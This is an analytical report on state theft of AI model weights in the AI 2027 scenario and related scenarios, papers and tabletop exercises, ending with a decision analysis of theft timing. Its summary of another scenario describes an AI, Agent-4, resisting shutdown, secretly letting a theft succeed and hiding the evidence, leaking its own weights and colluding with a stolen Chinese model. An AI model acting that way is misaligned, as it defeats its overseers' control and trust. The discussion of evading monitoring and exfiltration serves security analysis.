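| 417 MB a second | 2 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| 10 MB a second | 3.5 days | 9 days | 12 days |
| 1.3 MB a second | 27 days | 71 days | 89 days |

At the fastest rate, a thief could succeed even if noticed, because the company has only a few hours to react. At the slowest rate, a thief who is noticed on day 40 has copied less than half of Agent-3's weights. Under OpenBrain's new limit, a theft over the network could therefore work only if it stayed hidden.

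A slower theft also yields a more outdated model. OpenBrain updates its models constantly, and pieces of different versions don't fit together, so the thief has to keep copying one saved version while the company keeps improving its own. In June 2027, OpenBrain is progressing at about five times the normal speed. At that rate, a model that took three months to steal would arrive about fifteen months of normal progress behind.

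The network limits leave two gaps. Data centres that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly, so OpenBrain keeps the links between them open and adds monitoring and encryption. The limits also do nothing to stop people who get into the building, which is presumably why the Chinese doves discuss in August physically infiltrating a data centre.

The timing of the fix is a bigger problem. Dean writes that the main challenge in reaching WSL3 is restricting the fast connections out of data centres, and he expects American companies to get there in 2026. OpenBrain is at SL3 by the middle of that year. Yet in February 2027 the thieves can still send out 3 TB in two hours, and OpenBrain then reaches WSL4 by closing fast connections. If it had done this on Dean's schedule, the smash and grab would have failed and China would have had to attempt a hidden theft instead. Perhaps OpenBrain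 had restricted only some connections. Even so, the noisy theft depends on the leading company putting off a measure that AI 2027 describes as quick and fairly cheap.

In the Agent-3 footnote, WSL4 means that a theft would take more than three months, but Dean's definition requires only two. Copying a 10 TB file in two months would take a rate of about 1.9 MB a second. The difference is small, but it shows that AI 2027 uses the levels loosely.

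### How noisy the theft is

The label "non-covert" doesn't fit the thieves' methods well. A box in *AI 2027* describes them splitting up the transfers, hiding the data's destination, and either fooling the live monitoring or switching it off. In the main text, however, a monitoring system detects the theft. If the live monitoring failed, something else must have raised the alarm, or the disguise must have worked only for a while. The scenario doesn't make clear whether the alarm came before the last of the data had left.

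The best evidence that the theft is noisy is that the planners assumed in their mid-2026 debate that OpenBrain would detect it. The disguise is weak evidence either way, since it would suit both a thief who needed only two hours and one who hoped to stay hidden for good.

Hiding the destination of the data makes sense only if the thieves care whether or when they are blamed. *AI 2027* says that the signs of a state operation are unmistakable, but the operation could also be Russia's, since Russia is trying to steal the same model at the same time. The scenario doesn't explain how the President's advisers settled on China before he attacks DeepCent. They could have relied on intelligence sources or inferred it from who could use the weights, for example. If it had taken them a month, though, DeepCent would have had Agent-2 running well before the first American attack. The scenario leaves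 out the possibility that a thief who is sure of being detected can still gain a lot from slow attribution.

### The size of the file

The box puts Agent-2's file size at about 3 TB. Dean's supplement puts frontier models at 8 TB in December 2026 and 10 TB in April 2027, so a model stolen in February should be about three times as large. An earlier wording of the box, preserved in an appendix to another edition of *AI 2027*, gave 2.5 TB for a model with 5 trillion parameters stored at half precision. That allows only half a byte per parameter, whereas half precision normally takes two bytes, which would make the file 10 TB.

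The most likely explanation is that the thieves take a compressed copy. Companies often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and the thieves copy the weights from servers that are running Agent-2. A compressed copy performs slightly worse and is harder to train further, though DeepCent has trained its copy further by August.

The discrepancy matters little for a noisy theft, since an 8 TB file would take about five hours to transfer at the same rate. For a hidden theft under a strict limit, a compressed copy of Agent-3 would cut the transfer time from three months to one.

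The revision that raised the file size to 3 TB also changed how the thieves get past the encryption. The insider's access was enough in the earlier version, but in the current one they also need a technical attack to obtain the keys.

### From the polls to the plot

Dean used the workshop polls discussed earlier to set several dates in the story, and his notes show how he adjusted them. He raised the 46.9% chance of detection within a month "slightly" because the government is more involved with AI companies in the story, and he therefore has Washington find out within four weeks. A small increase was enough because a story has to either include an event or leave it out, and moving from 47% to just over 50% makes detection more likely than not.

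He could have given a better reason: the poll covered all kinds of theft, and the one in the story is noisy, so the chance should probably be well above 50%.

The second adjustment concerns security after the theft. Dean started from a 32.8% chance of reaching SL5 within six months, conditional on the government finding out about a theft by China, and turned it into an estimate of twelve months. That is reasonable if the chance of success is the same every month, since the chance would then reach 50% after about ten and a half months. It is less reasonable if the 32.8% partly reflects doubt that the government would try. Dean counts the twelve months from WSL3 in December 2026, so OpenBrain reaches WSL5 only ten months after the theft.

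In a third answer, the participants gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, or a site of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean also moved this up because of the story's faster progress and greater government involvement. He has the leading American company reach WSL5 at about the end of 2027.

Raising the chance of detection and bringing forward the date of strong security both strengthen the story's logic, since they favour a thief who expects to be caught and thinks time is short. Allowing a year to reach WSL5 weakens it, because OpenBrain is then exposed to the most capable attackers for most of 2027, while it is building Agent-3 and Agent-4.

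### Why China steals only once

Agent-3 exists by March 2027 and Agent-4 by September. Both are far more valuable than Agent-2, but China steals neither. According to Dean, OpenBrain is at WSL3 in April and WSL4 in August, and neither level is meant to stop the OC5 operation that China would presumably mount to steal either model. AI 2027 acknowledges this in its Agent-3 footnote and relies instead on American intelligence agencies, which are confident they would learn of the preparations in advance. The same agencies gave no warning of the theft of Agent-2, although they weren't yet on high alert.

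After publication, one reader called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice, and asked whether it could also copy the models by training on their outputs. One of the scenario's writers replied that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that leaving it out had been a toss-up. The writer recalled two main reasons for leaving it out. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and easily make another theft harder and lengthen the preparation it needed. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft wasn't worth the extra effort.

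The first reason, also given in the footnote, is only as strong as the limits on outgoing data. An outside reviewer who commented on the scenario before its release at first defended the limits but later doubted them. The reviewer guessed that China would have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4, at least the part of their ability that comes from the later stages of training and probably the full weights too. Developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more of that later training, and thieves might be able to compress a model further than the scenario assumes. Dean's figures also suggest that theft would get faster, since his frontier model shrinks from 10 TB in April to 5 TB in December as algorithms improve. At 1.3 MB a second, 5 TB takes 45 days to copy out, so OpenBrain would have to keep tightening its limits to hold the time at three months.

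The reviewer thought it possible that China would steal only one model. Progress in the story is so fast that there is time for only a few operations lasting a month or more, and OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good.

The second reason, that a lag of two or three months is too short to be worth closing, doesn't fit the rest of the scenario, because a month's lead means more when research moves faster. In the second half of 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is between about 1.5 and 2, so a six-month lead is worth nine to twelve months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier climbs from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead is worth between 20 and 50 months. China is therefore much further behind in research, even though the lag is shorter. In August its leaders conclude that small differences in AI ability now mean critical gaps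 in military power later, and the doves propose trying again.

China may be unable to steal again. The first theft relied on an insider, and American investigators catch the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain in August. Losing its spies would be a good reason for China to steal only once, and a better one than the lag, but the loss results from the race in general as much as from the February theft.

If a second theft had about even odds of success, the planners in 2026 were too sure that they would get only one chance. They had good reason to steal Agent-1 that summer, because its weights would have been useful immediately and they might still have stolen Agent-2 or Agent-3 later. Passing up Agent-1 makes sense only if stealing it would have prevented them from stealing Agent-2. That is more plausible than the claim that they could never steal again, because OpenBrain would presumably have closed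 its fast connections after a theft in 2026, as it did after February.

*AI 2027* now includes notes that push back the arrival of powerful AI, but none of them changes the theft. A note from July 2025 makes the median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later. Slower progress would give OpenBrain more time to improve its security before it had anything like Agent-2, which might rule out a noisy theft. It would also keep a stolen model useful for longer, so a thief could spend three months copying it and would have less reason to accept being caught.

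## Other scenarios, strategy papers and tabletop exercises

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders expect OpenBrain to notice the theft, and they weigh that risk months before they order it. Several other writers describe a state stealing an AI model or warn that one will. In most of their work the theft simply succeeds, and the state rarely expects to be detected.

### The same theft in a closer American race

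The scenario closest to *AI 2027* is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project and written by an author who signs as Steven. It keeps the original dates but changes two parts of the story. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and Agent-4, a model whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, fights back when OpenBrain tries to shut it down.

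In early 2027 DeepCent is more than six months behind, and China has spies in every leading American company. Chinese leaders learn what Agent-2 can do and order their hackers to steal its weights. The theft is "not subtle" but it works, and DeepCent starts adapting the model for release as Deep-1. Steven doesn't show Chinese leaders debating whether to wait or whether they would get another chance. The Americans notice the theft, but Steven leaves open whether its planners expected them to.

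China also faces less retaliation than in the original story. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three American companies and tightens their contracts, but Steven describes no cyberattacks on DeepCent and no sanctions. The White House is much tougher in November, after Agent-4 has leaked its own weights across the internet. It threatens to expel the diplomats of any country that runs the model and to broadly restrict trade with that country, and it urges its allies to do the same. Agent-4 is far more dangerous than Agent-2, which explains some of the difference. Still, a planner in Beijing would have to consider such penalties before stealing Agent-2, though Washington does not impose them for that theft in either scenario.

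China steals weights again in October, by which time Chinese attempts to do so are common. Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, expects the company to shut it down, so it lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence. The hackers don't know they have help and use an approach similar to the one used to steal Agent-2, so they have good reason to expect discovery. This makes the October theft better evidence of a willingness to be caught than the earlier one, even though nobody catches them.

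It also complicates the idea that a thief gets only one chance. China keeps trying after the first theft, so failed attempts can't be doing it much harm. But the only later attempt that Steven shows succeeding needs help from the model being stolen, which suggests that ordinary attempts had become much harder.

Steven thinks many of the same dynamics would appear if the story took place in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how quickly AI improves once it speeds up its own development than on when that begins. He still assumes fast progress in these later versions.

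### Aschenbrenner's automated researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about the theft of weights in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worries most that China or another adversary will steal an AI that can do AI research, just before such systems begin improving themselves very rapidly. Even a thief that had been far behind could put the copies to work at once, and any American lead would vanish.

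Aschenbrenner expects that once foreign governments understand what is at stake, they will be willing to "pay any cost" to get into the laboratories. He imagines them committing billions of dollars, thousands of employees and perhaps special operations teams. A government that would send a strike team would probably tolerate being noticed. But he doesn't discuss whether the thief expects to be detected, why it would steal openly, or how the United States would respond.

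Aschenbrenner's view of computing power makes a stronger case for a theft that will be detected than the view in *AI 2027* does. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent falls behind again within months of the theft because it lacks chips. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build data centres much faster than the United States, so matching American models might be enough for it to win. If he is right, a single theft could decide the race, and even immediate detection would hardly matter. If chips hold China back, the theft gains it a few months and exposes it to tighter export controls.

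Aschenbrenner thinks security good enough to stop a state takes years to build. A security expert told him that if China made the theft its top priority, it could probably take the weights even after a private company's crash security programme, and that only something like a government project would cut the chance to single digits. A state would therefore have plenty of time. But Aschenbrenner also predicts that Washington will eventually find the situation unbearable and order a security crackdown, perhaps only on the verge of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A thief who believed both claims would wait for a model worth having and then move fast.

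He also thinks that stealing methods is an easier route, at least for a time. In 2024 he considered stolen methods more important than stolen weights, and estimated that they would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not have helped China much. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Public evidence is not enough to establish whether they did.

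### Theft as a covert act

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, place the theft of weights in a wider contest. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival states will sabotage any AI project that threatens them, and they give an example of an escalation ladder with five steps:

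1. Spying on a developer's communications, devices and buildings.
2. Stealing model weights, or covertly degrading training runs and chips.
3. Openly attacking data centres or power plants by cyberattack, or deleting code.
4. Physically attacking data centres or their power plants.
5. Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues put theft in the second step of their ranking, alongside covert sabotage and below an open cyberattack. If the United States accepted this ranking, it would presumably respond to a theft covertly, and the thief could bear the retaliation. But theft fits poorly in that step, because the other acts there damage the victim's project, while theft speeds up the thief's. A government that believed the stolen weights were worth years of research might rank the theft much higher.

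They also call security that could stop a superpower implausible, because it would take years and drive away foreign talent. At most American AI companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They recommend defending against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead, and they think the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A state that expected Washington to follow this advice would not need to rush to steal weights before security improved. It could steal quietly, more than once, and avoid most of the retaliation.

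One of their security proposals would make a noticed theft less valuable. A company could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that it has hidden backdoors in its weights. The thief would then have to check the stolen model before trusting it with research, while the company moved ahead. A company that knows of a theft can time the announcement to do the thief the most harm, but one that doesn't know can only issue a general warning in advance.

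The same problem is worse in Steven's scenario. DeepCent's staff tell Deep-1 to study the stolen Agent-4 cautiously in case of American trickery. But Deep-1's goals conflict with those of its developers, and the two models secretly join forces against both countries. Agent-4 still speeds up China's research so much that the United States falls behind for the first time, but China's leaders no longer control the model they stole. The usual case for stealing weights depends on the thief being able to safely put a rival's model in charge of its research, which could easily be false.

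### Theft as a premise in policy arguments

Policy writers often mention theft without describing a specific one. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025), an essay on the limits of transparency as a safeguard, includes a warning that China could develop artificial general intelligence first, either largely on its own or through espionage, sabotage or both. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the belief that foreign powers have probably penetrated their targets already, and that China has the talent, energy and (for now) chips to be a serious competitor. Parts of these accounts involve no theft of weights. The stronger China's own laboratories are, and the more they already learn in secret, the less they would gain from a theft that would be detected.

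*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites theft as a reason for the United States not to race to build superintelligence. If capable states can steal weights despite strict security, the United States may be unable to keep any lead it gains by racing. This argument holds whether or not the theft is detected, so it has no bearing on whether a state would choose a theft it knew would be detected.

Of these texts, only *AI 2027* shows leaders who expect the theft to be detected and go ahead anyway, though the October theft in Steven's scenario implies the same attitude. The table gives details of each text.

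| Text | Thief and date | Does the thief expect detection? | Cost to the thief | Assumptions that carry the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | China, February 2027 | Yes, and its leaders discuss it in advance | Ineffective cyberattacks, tighter security, military tension | One chance, falling value, improving security |
| AI Futures Project, Agent-2 | China, early 2027 | Steven doesn't say, but the victim notices | Tighter security | Stolen weights speed up research |
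| AI Futures Project, Agent-4 | China, October 2027 | Probably, but the victim doesn't notice | No retaliation, but the stolen model works against China | Stolen weights speed up research |
| Situational Awareness | China or another adversary, just before AI automates research | Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss it | Huge spending, no response described | Stolen weights speed up research |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival superpower, no date | The authors class theft as covert | Some escalation, below an open cyberattack | Retaliation is bearable |
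| War on the Rocks | China, no date | The essay treats espionage in general | No response described | Espionage could put China ahead |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Rivals of the United States, no date | The argument doesn't depend on it | No response described | Stolen weights let rivals keep pace |

Only *AI 2027* explains at any length why a state would accept detection. The other texts rely mainly on the claim that a stolen model would help the thief a great deal, which applies just as much to covert theft.

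### The games behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* does not report how many of the exercises included a theft of weights, how often the victim noticed, or how the other players responded.

Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one of the group's games, played after *AI 2027* appeared. A dozen people took part, with roles including a US President, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. A member of the *AI 2027* team ran the game in 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to find out what it valued. AI improved at the rate forecast in *AI 2027*, so the players had two reasons to steal, as in the scenario, because a stolen model is useful and because it goes out of date quickly.

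Another player has described a variant in which China's leaders are competent, very worried about AI, and unwilling to accept either American dominance or the risk of human extinction. China could offer nothing to persuade an American side set on racing ahead, and the AIs won easily. At one point conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. The player doesn't mention a theft of weights, but the account is a short list of lessons and may leave out a lot. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

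That game began about nine months before superintelligence. If it kept the dates of *AI 2027*, it opened around March 2027, a month after the theft of Agent-2, so the players would have had to decide only what to do next.

Contrary Research offers a game set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*. The storyline includes China's two-hour theft of weights and the American cyberattacks that follow. Teams negotiate and submit decisions in private, and an AI game master works out the consequences. Because the theft is part of the storyline, the game's results can't be evidence that a state would steal.

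### Exercises at universities and institutes

*Intelligence Rising* is the main game with separate origins. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it so that decision-makers could test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk. It has five versions, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States as well as technology companies.

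According to one group that played a session, each turn a team spent talent points on research and took two further actions, using resources such as its budget or international influence. A game master decided how the actions turned out. The board listed research papers and products, and unlocking a paper made new products available.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have analysed the game using the experience of the people who run it. Axios reports that technology firms generally end up in a race, and that they often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a very powerful AI. This supports part of the case for noisy theft, since players who will use force would presumably accept being caught stealing. But force is also an alternative to theft, because an attacker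 can stop a rival without having the chips to run a stolen model.

Other exercises are more informative about the victim's response. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the American President after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. An unexplained transfer of model weights could raise the same question of who was responsible, because a model might have copied itself out, as Agent-4 does in Steven's scenario. Settling that question would delay the response.

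RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Governments that had to rely on a developer's own account of its model couldn't confidently judge the risk. After a theft, Washington would need to learn quickly what the stolen model could do, mainly from the company that built it. These findings also suggest that retaliation would be slower, but they don't show that it would be milder.

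*Red Kraken*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a game in which members of two US House committees took part. A bipartisan group played Washington in a scenario that opened in summer 2027. A custom AI agent played Beijing, using Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. The records give Beijing's moves a firmer basis than a player's guess. But they include only detected operations, so an agent built on them can't reflect how often Chinese planners stayed hidden, or whether they minded being detected.

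### How much a player's choice can show

Tabletop games are good at bringing out options that a single author would miss and showing how one side's move changes what the other side wants. A player in charge of China who is losing the race has to find a response, which makes theft, a blockade, a treaty and missiles easier to imagine. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Steven ends with a grand treaty after months of upheaval. Kokotajlo found that too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's games.

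He was treating how often an event happens in games as evidence about the real world, which would be a mistake for theft. The players mostly aren't Chinese officials, and those who get caught don't lose their careers or risk a war. Organisers also choose what players know. In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), an exercise in Washington, the Institute for Security and Technology used its own research to provide background before the crisis began. If the designers believe stolen weights are extremely valuable, the players will probably act on that belief.

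Sanctions and prosecutions take months or years to hurt, so a game that stops soon after superintelligence also ends before players feel them. Real leaders might ignore such penalties too, but only if they were confident that superintelligence was close, whereas players know it is close because the facilitator tells them.

Players also miss plausible strategies. A reader of *AI 2027* suggested several that the scenario had left out, and one of its writers replied that they were plausible but had never come up in the group's games, perhaps for lack of imagination. Chance also explains some omissions, since a move that players make in one game out of ten would be absent from all 25 games about 7% of the time.

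### Shared authors and sources

The same theft appears in several scenarios, papers and games, but these are not all independent because much of the agreement comes from a small circle of people. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland helped choose the events in Steven's scenario. Steven wanted to change two features of *AI 2027* and let the consequences follow, so he largely inherited the theft of Agent-2. The same organisation runs the games that informed both stories.

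Many of these texts also cite one another or the same sources. Aschenbrenner calls RAND's 2024 report the best public resource on securing weights, and *AI 2027* takes its security levels from that report. A forum post, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, relies on Aschenbrenner and RAND to argue that companies are far from being able to stop states. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the RAND report and the study of *Intelligence Rising*. *America's Superintelligence Project* and a 2026 paper on the dangers of racing, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, link to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Citing a source doesn't prove that a writer borrowed its conclusion, and some of these writers disagree strongly about what the United States should do. But if RAND's experts overestimated how easily states can steal weights, most of these texts would share the error.

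A standard formula estimates that *n* equally reliable sources whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *r* are worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent sources. With seven texts and a correlation of 0.7, which is only a guess, that is about 1.3 independent sources. The most independent evidence, from *Intelligence Rising*, is about races and military action and offers little on whether a thief would accept detection.

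These texts could also affect what they describe. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by promoting a view of AI as a national security contest. Chinese planners could decide to act sooner after reading American warnings that security will soon tighten. Reading about a two-hour theft could also lead American companies to close their fast connections early.

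## Decision analysis: when a detected theft beats waiting or hiding

A short calculation can supply some of the reasoning that *AI 2027* leaves out when China's leaders decide to wait rather than steal Agent-1. The calculation is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers. It shows which choice each assumption favors and how strongly, but not how likely a theft is.

### Stealing now or waiting

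Suppose a state can steal a leading model's weights only once and is sure that the victim will notice. Five quantities matter:

- *V* is the value of today's weights to the thief.
- *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- *c* is the cost of being caught, which the thief pays whether or not it gets the weights.
- *g* is the value of the best model one period from now, as a multiple of today's.
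- *h* is the chance that better security closes the opportunity in the meantime.

Stealing now is worth *pV* − *c*. A thief who waits gets nothing and pays nothing if security closes the opportunity, so waiting is worth (1 − *h*)(*pgV* − *c*). Waiting is therefore the better choice when

(1 − *h*)(*pgV* − *c*) > *pV* − *c*

If *V* is 10, *p* is 80% and *c* is 2, stealing now is worth 8 − 2 = 6. If the next model will be worth 50% more, stealing it is worth 12 − 2 = 10, and the thief should wait if *h* is below 40%. If the next model will be worth 10% more, the thief should wait only if *h* is below about 12%. For other values, this table gives the *h* below which the thief should wait.

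| Cost of being caught | Next model worth 10% more | Next model worth 50% more | Next model worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% | 57% |
| 6 | 29% | 67% | 80% |

A larger penalty gives the thief more reason to wait, because it takes a larger share of the value of today's model than of the next one. With a penalty of 6, stealing today's model is worth a net 2 and stealing the next one is worth a net 6. A threat to retaliate may therefore at first postpone the theft until there is a more dangerous model to steal.

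The threat deters the theft of today's model only if the cost exceeds *pV*, which is 8 here. Even then, the thief may wait for a better model. A cost of 10 makes stealing today's model an expected loss but leaves an expected profit of 2 on a model worth 50% more, so a fixed penalty deters less as models improve. The value of *h* above which stealing now beats waiting also falls. If each model is worth 50% more than the one before and the cost stays at 2, this threshold drops from 40% for the first model to 37.5% for the second and approaches 33% for later ones. A thief who estimated *h* at 38% in every period would pass up the first model and steal the second.

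The threshold also depends on how much the leaders think today's weights are worth. It is 57% if they value them at 4 and 34% if they value them at 100. Leaders who value the weights less would therefore wait longer, and those who value them below 2.5 would not steal today's model at all.

If *g* is 1 or less, the thief never gains by waiting and should steal at once or not at all. The reason to steal early is the risk that better security will make a later theft impossible. Scenario writers often cite the falling value of stolen weights instead, but the progress that makes a stolen copy obsolete also makes the next model more valuable. Fast progress is a reason to copy the weights quickly and use them at once, not to steal them sooner.

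A state with spies inside the company might also learn of a security upgrade in advance. If half the time it got enough warning to steal today's model just before the upgrade, the threshold would rise from 40% to 57%. Such a thief would tend to steal shortly before an upgrade, so a company that published its security timetable would be telling thieves how long they could wait.

### Published models of timing

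The closest published work, Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), is about computer break-ins in general. They asked when a state should use secret access to a rival's computers, given that using it may ruin it. They describe the access with two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone, which corresponds to 1 − *h*. Stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if the state uses it now. Access that allows only one noisy theft has a Stealth of zero.

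In their model the stakes vary at random from year to year, and the state knows only the current ones. Its best policy is to act whenever the stakes reach some threshold. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, *w* a discount on future gains, *P* Persistence and *S* Stealth. The value *R* of the resource is then

*R* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

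Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which a die roll sets each year's stakes and *w* is 0.9. If Persistence is 80% and Stealth is 40%, the state should act on a roll of 3 or more. If Persistence is 10% and Stealth is 5%, it should act on any roll, because it will probably lose the resource anyway. High Stealth also favours acting on any roll, because the state can probably use the resource again.

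A state gains more by waiting when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. For a resource with 80% Persistence that works only once, their formula gives a threshold of 3 if the payoffs run from 1 to 6. If the payoffs instead double with each step, from 1 to 32, the state should wait for one of the top two, 16 or 32. A state that expects one or two models to decide the AI race should pass up the others, as the Chinese leaders do with Agent-1.

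That result depends on the thief having only one chance. In the illustration with *V* at 10, suppose a thief who steals today's model has a 30% chance of stealing the next one. If the second theft is worth its full 10, the threshold for waiting falls from 40% to 10%, and with a 40% chance of a second theft, waiting is never better. If the second theft is worth only the improvement over the model already stolen, even a 50% chance lowers the threshold only to 30%. If a second theft was as plausible as one *AI 2027* writer thought, either calculation weakens the case for passing up Agent-1.

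Axelrod and Iliev also report that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers, so a resource built on one such flaw would have a Persistence close to 100%. Stealing weights probably takes several things at once, such as an insider and a fast connection. An operation with five parts, each with a 95% chance of lasting the year, would have a 77% chance of keeping all five. Persistence also falls as more people search for flaws, which gives every holder a reason to act sooner. Better AI tools for finding flaws would presumably have the same effect.

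Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the model leaves out losses and treats each year's stakes as unrelated to the last. They cite the reported American bugging of Angela Merkel's phone as an operation whose discovery damaged relations between allies. They add a loss to the model and prove that a state should act at once or never if gains are steady or shrinking. The illustration gives the same answer when *g* is 1 or less, so the dilemma in *AI 2027* arises only because the target keeps improving.

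The results for unpredictable gains are mixed. In one set of 10,000 simulations, the best date to act was early when random swings were large and late when they were small. With numbers chosen to fit Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, acting immediately was always best when swings were small but only about 35% of the time when they were larger. The simulations also pick the best date after the whole path of gains is known, which no planner can do, so they are a poor guide to how uncertainty about future models should affect a thief's timing.

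An academic writing on a University of Kent blog objected more broadly that Axelrod and Iliev's model requires users to guess probabilities and "measure some unmeasurables". This objection applies at least as well to the illustration here. The illustration's thresholds are useful mainly for checking whether the leaders in a story could hold beliefs that make their choice sensible.

States also misjudge when to use something that works only once. China cut off exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler in 2010. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to wait for higher stakes. That conclusion now looks weaker in one respect, because many foreign manufacturers still depended on China's rare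 earths when it restricted exports again in 2025. A victim's determination to close a gap is only weak evidence that it will, and a state stealing weights could likewise overestimate or underestimate how far the victim will close it.

### Noisy or hidden theft

A state that has decided to steal today's model still has to choose between a noisy and a hidden theft. Suppose a hidden theft takes six months, succeeds 80% of the time like the noisy one, and is caught half the time, which cuts the expected penalty from 2 to 1. If the weights lose 10% of their value each month, a model worth 10 at the start is worth about 5.3 when the copy is complete. The hidden theft is then worth about 3.3, against 6 for the noisy one. If the weights lose only 2% a month, the hidden theft is worth about 6.1, slightly more than the noisy one. The two are equal when the weights lose about 2.2% a month.

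Other assumptions change the result a good deal:

| Case | Noisy theft | Hidden theft, 10% lost a month | Hidden theft, 2% lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Cost of being caught rises to 6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| A caught hidden theft always fails, so half succeed | 6.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Limits on outgoing data cut noisy success to 40% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.1 |

A greater loss from retaliation favours hiding, because the noisy thief always suffers it and the hidden thief suffers it half the time. With a loss of 6, the noisy theft is better only if the weights lose more than about 7.5% of their value a month. So a threat of retaliation can push a thief to delay the theft or to steal slowly, in a way the victim may never discover.

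Assuming that both thefts succeed equally often favors the hidden theft, because the company can cut it off partway. Limits on outgoing data, however, hinder the noisy theft more. If the weights lose 10% of their value each month, the noisy theft is better only if it has at least about a 53% chance of success.

A hidden thief that escapes notice also keeps its access and can steal the next model. Suppose it continues until the victim catches it, and that each new model is worth 10 at the start of each attempt. If that value falls by 10% a month, the total expected value of hidden theft passes the noisy theft's 6 only with the fourth attempt, two years in. If it falls by 2% a month, hidden theft is slightly ahead after one attempt and further ahead after two. A state that expects the race to last many years therefore has much more reason to hide than one that expects it to end in months.

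Gradual percentage losses may also understate how much a close competitor loses by waiting. If China is only about half a year behind, it would be close to having a model similar to a public American one by the time it completed a six-month theft.

Sabotage also weakens the case for a noisy theft. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. If the victim could delay the thief's use of the weights by as long, a noisy theft of weights that lose 10% of their value a month would fall in value from 6 to about 2.3. A hidden theft would be worth about the same if the victim carried out the same sabotage whenever it found out.

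### What the calculation leaves out

The number *c* covers several different losses, including loss of access. The spies who help with a noisy theft may also supply research methods, and an investigation could expose them. If those methods were worth 0.5 a month to the state and rebuilding the network took a year, losing them would add 6 to *c* and cancel the gain from the theft. A state that shared Aschenbrenner's view of how much stolen methods matter would be reluctant to risk losing them for one set of weights.

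Planners may also misjudge the consequences. Stuxnet's code escaped and became public, which its designers probably hadn't expected. Axelrod and Iliev think the planners may have given too little weight to the precedent they were breaking. A state that expects its theft to be detected is less likely to be surprised by exposure, but it could still misjudge how the victim will react.

The chance of escalation can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If a theft carried a 1% chance of a war that the thief valued at −500, the expected loss would rise by 5, to 7. Stealing now would then be worth only 1, and the thief should wait unless *h* is above 80%. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of war from a 0.2% chance, so leaders who made this calculation honestly would reach very different answers. Cautious leaders might decide against the theft even when its expected value looked favourable.

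The calculation also assumes a single thief, whereas Russia and China are rivals for the same model in *AI 2027*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's own plans close the opportunity in the next period, and a 30% chance that another state steals first and the company tightens security in response. The combined chance that the opportunity closes is 44%, which is above the 40% threshold, so the state does better to steal now than to wait. Each state could reason this way about the other and steal sooner than it had intended.

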